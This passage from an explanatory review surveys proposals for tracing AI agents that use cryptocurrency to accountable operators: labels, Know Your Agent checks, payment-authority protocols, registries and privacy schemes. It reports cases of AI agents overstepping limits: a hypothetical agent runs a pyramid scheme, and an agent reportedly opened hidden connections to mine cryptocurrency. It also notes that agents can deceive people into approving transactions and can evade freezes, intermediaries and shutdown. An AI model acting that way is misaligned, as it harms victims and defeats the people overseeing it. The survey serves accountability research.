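Aravind's remedy is a field called `opr`, for "operator of record". It contains the word "human" or "agent" and, optionally, an identifier:

`"opr": {"class": "agent", "id": "agent-7f3a"}`

The field goes inside a signed record of the action, and the signer vouches for it. In Aravind's example of a credential shown from a wallet, the signer is the wallet's provider. The signature proves that the provider applied the label and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the label is correct. The draft doesn't specify how a wallet would check this. A wallet could detect an agent that connects through an official interface, but it might not detect software that taps the screen as a person would. If a voter copied an agent's answer by hand, "human" would correctly describe who operated the wallet, even though the agent had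 chosen the vote.

Aravind expects some people to hide their agents. A website must not trust a label outside the signed record, and it can't take a missing label as a sign of a human, because the field is optional. The draft also forbids the software that accepts or refuses a request from using the label in that decision, but otherwise leaves each service free to decide what to do with it. Aravind advises services never to grant more access because of the label, so a false "human" label gets the sender no more access than leaving the field out. A service that wanted to turn agents away would still depend on honest labels.

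"Operator" here means whatever operated the wallet, so in the teacher's case the field would identify the agent, not any of the five parties. Aravind explicitly leaves remedies and obligations out of the proposal. The draft is at a very early stage. Aravind, an independent researcher, submitted the first version as an individual on 19 July 2026, and it expires on 20 January 2027.

### Know Your Agent

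Banks have long had to identify their customers under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Gong proposes a counterpart for agents, called Know Your Agent, which consists of five checks. The framework lists the evidence that a firm should collect, but how much of that evidence the firm can verify varies a good deal:

| Check | Question | What a firm could verify | What may be only a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
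| Identity | Who runs the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | That the person or company exists | That this party really runs the agent |
| Capability | What can it do? | Its results in a test | That it still uses the same model and tools |
| Authority | What may it do? | Spending limits in the wallet's code | Limits that exist only in a written policy |
| Provenance | What led to this action? | Payments and signed delivery receipts | The instruction, if the operator keeps the only log |
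| Recourse | Who can stop it or put things right? | A working pause control, or an insurance contract | A promise to compensate victims |

Gong stresses that capability is different from authority. The teacher's agent could create a token, but she had authorised it only to trade ether. A firm that had checked both might have noticed that the wallet would sign anything the agent requested. The firm would also have to repeat its checks, because the developer could pass them and change the model or the tools the next day.

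The firm has to gather this evidence from many places because there is no standard format for it yet. Some narrower schemes provide part of it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes one, KYAPay, which also uses the name Know Your Agent. It puts verified identity claims and payment details into one digital token, so an agent can sign up with a new service and pay it in a single step.

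*Binding Agent ID* (2025) connects the identity check to the blockchain. The user first passes a KYC check based on zero-knowledge proofs. The agent's smart contract then records the user's identity contract as its owner. This is better evidence than an ERC-8004 entry, but it identifies only one of the parties, and the person who passed the check may have left every decision about the agent to someone else.

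### Checking the authority behind each payment

A person's identity and a general description of their agent don't show whether the agent may make a particular payment. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol for checking this just before the money moves. They are executives of ChainIT, which offers the protocol, and their paper presents a design without an independent test.

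Suppose a company lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to 1,000 dollars at a time and 5,000 dollars a day. A payment would go roughly like this:

1. A finance director whose identity ChainIT has verified, and who has the authority to delegate, grants these powers to the agent. The system keeps a permanent record of the grant, its limits and its end date.
2. The agent proposes a payment. Software hashes the details, including the payer, recipient, amount and currency, to produce a digest.
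3. The system checks that the request comes from the registered agent, that the grant is still valid and that the payment is within its limits. It then reserves the amount, so two payments at the same moment can't use the same part of the daily allowance.
4. If the recipient is new or the amount is too high, a person with their own authority over such payments has to approve that exact digest after a biometric check.
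5. The system issues a credential that works once, for that digest only. Software at the bank or wallet recalculates the digest from the payment it is about to send, and refuses if the two differ.

If someone changed the recipient's account number after the approval, the digest would change and the payment would fail. The system also rejects outdated information about whether a grant is still valid. If the policy allows information up to 15 minutes old and the payment's risk level allows an hour, the shorter limit applies, so the system would reject a record from 20 minutes ago.

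The protocol thus verifies that a registered agent had permission for this exact payment, but it relies on trust for other facts. The digest can include an invoice's hash, which shows that nobody has altered the invoice but not that the supplier delivered anything. The protocol also depends on the institutions that use it for some of the evidence about people and companies. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code inside the registered agent could use the agent's key.

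On a blockchain, the protocol works only if the agent can't sign without it. To ensure this, a custody service might hold the key, or a smart contract might reject payments that lack approval. An agent with the private key of an ordinary EOA could bypass the protocol. The protocol is therefore useful to a company that wants to control its own agents and prove to others that it does, but a stranger can't use it to find out who is behind an unknown address.

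### AgentCity's human principal

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain economy of agents in which every agent has a human principal. When an agent creates another, the new agent has the same principal, so even a long chain of agents leads back to one person. When an agent breaks the rules, a panel of human adjudicators can take the principal's deposit, reduce the agent's reputation or freeze the agent.

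The contract stores the principal as an address. In Ruan and Zhang's outline of the code, an agent can register if it meets these conditions:

- Its identifier has the right format.
- The address in the field `humanPrincipal` is not zero.
- The agent's own address isn't already registered or banned.
- It pays a deposit, by default 1,000 units of currency.

The contract verifies the deposit but not the human principal, whom the operator simply declares. It doesn't require a signature from the principal's address, so an operator could name a stranger's address or a second address of their own. ERC-8004 at least requires such a signature for payment wallets. A built-in agent, the Registrar, enrols new agents, but its listed operations cover the new agent's identifier and reputation, not the principal's identity.

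The deposit discourages Sybil identities. Someone who wanted 50 fake agents would have to lock up 50,000 units, though they would get the money back if the agents left without being banned. The deposit also gives the adjudicators something to confiscate when the named principal is false. But Ruan and Zhang also claim that sanctions reach "a human with legal standing", which is true only if something outside the contract connects the address to a person. Their planned experiment doesn't test this, since it leaves out principals who deliberately misuse their agents.

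### What agents could do with cryptocurrency

Some agents may have no cooperative operator to name, which is the case that most worries Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. In their main example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They expect harm of three kinds:

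- **Autonomy:** Nobody may be able to stop the agent's transactions or reverse them. The contract could go on taking victims' money after someone had switched off the agent.
- **Anonymity:** Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an agent was involved. It would then be hard to know how common such schemes were.
- **Automaticity:** A smart contract can guarantee payment, so people may work for the agent or sell it computing power without trusting it or knowing what it is.

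Even finding the operator may not be enough to stop an agent. Some developers spread an agent across a network of sealed machines, so there may be no single host that can switch it off.

The pyramid scheme is hypothetical, but Marino and Juels also list real mishaps. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give someone $100 worth of SOL, Solana's currency, but sent tokens worth $450,000 instead. An agent at Alibaba opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. These cases show that agents can lose money by mistake or seek it without instruction. They are weaker evidence that such harms are "categorically new", since people have run pyramid schemes on blockchains for years. Marino and Juels reply that agents add scale, unpredictable errors and goals of their own.

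One of Marino and Juels's proposals doesn't require anyone to know in advance which addresses belong to agents. Companies that can already freeze cryptocurrency could hold an unusual-looking transaction until someone provides evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check in a phone app. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was 4,500 times the intended amount, so a company able to hold it would have had good reason to ask for that evidence. A thief could try to avoid the check by sending many small payments. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent might deceive people into approving its transactions without thinking.

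They want to apply other safeguards, such as spending limits and reversible transactions, mainly to agents, because ordinary users might reject them. But this would require recognising agents, which they acknowledge is hard on a blockchain.

### Where someone can step in

Checks like these need an intermediary, a company that the money or the signature has to pass through. According to Marino and Juels, the main opportunities for them come when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, use a stablecoin, or let a company hold their keys.

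| Intermediary | What it can do | How an agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Identify customers, refuse or hold withdrawals | Use an exchange with lax checks, or spend the cryptocurrency directly |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its tokens at an address | Swap them for a currency that has no issuer |
| Hosted wallet service | Identify customers, ask for approval before signing | Hold its own key |
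| None, with a self-held key and ether | – | – |

Before the 50-dollar swap, the issuer of USDC could freeze the money. Afterwards the teacher's agent holds ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. The Swiss wallet service could still refuse to sign the next transaction. But if the agent held its own key, it could send the ether anywhere, and no node would require a name.

Even an exchange with strict identity checks knows who opened the account and which address received the withdrawal, but not who controls that address a week later or whether an agent chose what to do with the money. Its records still help investigators, who can follow payments from a suspicious address until they reach an exchange that has the customer's name.

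The rules in force in 2026 mostly apply to such intermediaries. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites a US rule requiring banks to have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. Gong lists the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which covers cryptocurrency service providers and includes anti-money-laundering measures. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms' technology risks, including their dependence on outside suppliers. As a comparison, Aravind cites an EU rule on electronic payments that requires payment companies to make the payer aware of the amount and the recipient, though it doesn't cover credential wallets.

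The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems more generally. According to Gong, its transparency rules start in August 2026, and its rules for high-risk systems will follow on a revised timetable. These laws can affect the teacher's agent through the companies that build it, run it or handle its money, but they don't add an operator's name to a blockchain address and can't make a node reject a valid transaction.

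*How to Count AIs* proposes a national registry for legal entities built around AI agents. The registry would record who owns each entity and which public keys its managers use. Another party could then check a signature against the registry, which would take 100 to 300 milliseconds by the paper's estimate. As with ERC-8004, an agent outside the registry would remain unidentified, but businesses could refuse to deal with it.

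### The privacy objection

A public link between names and addresses would expose far more than the transaction in dispute. Anyone who knew the teacher's address could see her balance and all her past and future trades. A small company's competitors could work out its income and perhaps its customers. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies which learn people's identities can use them for commercial advantage, so an operator has good reason not to identify itself to every platform its agent visits.

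Selective disclosure, in which people prove one fact without revealing the rest, answers part of this objection. The EU's digital identity wallet lets users choose which details to reveal in each interaction. An agent's operator could similarly prove that it is a registered company in a certain country without giving its name. Blackburn and colleagues propose letting a bank tell another party that a payment is on hold without revealing the confidential reason. Aravind's field can contain only the word "agent", which reveals nothing about any person.

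*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) goes furthest towards privacy. It treats whoever controls a certain public key as the operator, and no authority registers them. Other agents can vouch for the key's agents and record how they behaved, but someone harmed by one of those agents has nobody to sue.

He and colleagues try to keep the operator's name secret without losing the possibility of a lawsuit. They describe a Chinese national system that divides the information between two government bodies:

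| Who | What they know |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's verified identity, but not their agents |
| State Information Center | Which agent belongs to which pseudonym, but not the person's identity |
| Websites and other businesses | The agent's identifier only |

When a service requires accountability, the agent signs each request. If the agent later causes harm, a legal authority can use the signature to identify the agent. The authority can require the State Information Center to provide the pseudonym and then require the ministry to name the person behind it, since neither body can identify the person on its own.

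The protection is weaker than it would be with cryptography that made misuse impossible. He and colleagues acknowledge that a state with power over both bodies can identify anyone, but argue that having to ask both leaves a record. How much this protects people depends on the courts and officials involved. Even without a name, a service can link all the signed requests it receives from the same agent, and on a public blockchain anyone could do so.

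Several of the authors work for organisations behind the system. They wrote before its launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from its use.

He and colleagues argue that victims have a legally enforceable remedy only if the agent can be reliably traced to a legal person, since neither a bad reputation nor a detailed log compensates anyone. This is convincing for large losses, but for small ones, a deposit that covers the loss can compensate the victim without identifying the operator.

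Tracing an agent to a legal person may also lead to someone who is real and correctly identified but not actually responsible for it. He and colleagues call such a person a straw principal. Like the people who lend their keys, a straw principal might accept a small fee to register an agent and never learn what it does. A court could then find that person's name in the records and still have to work out who had run the agent.
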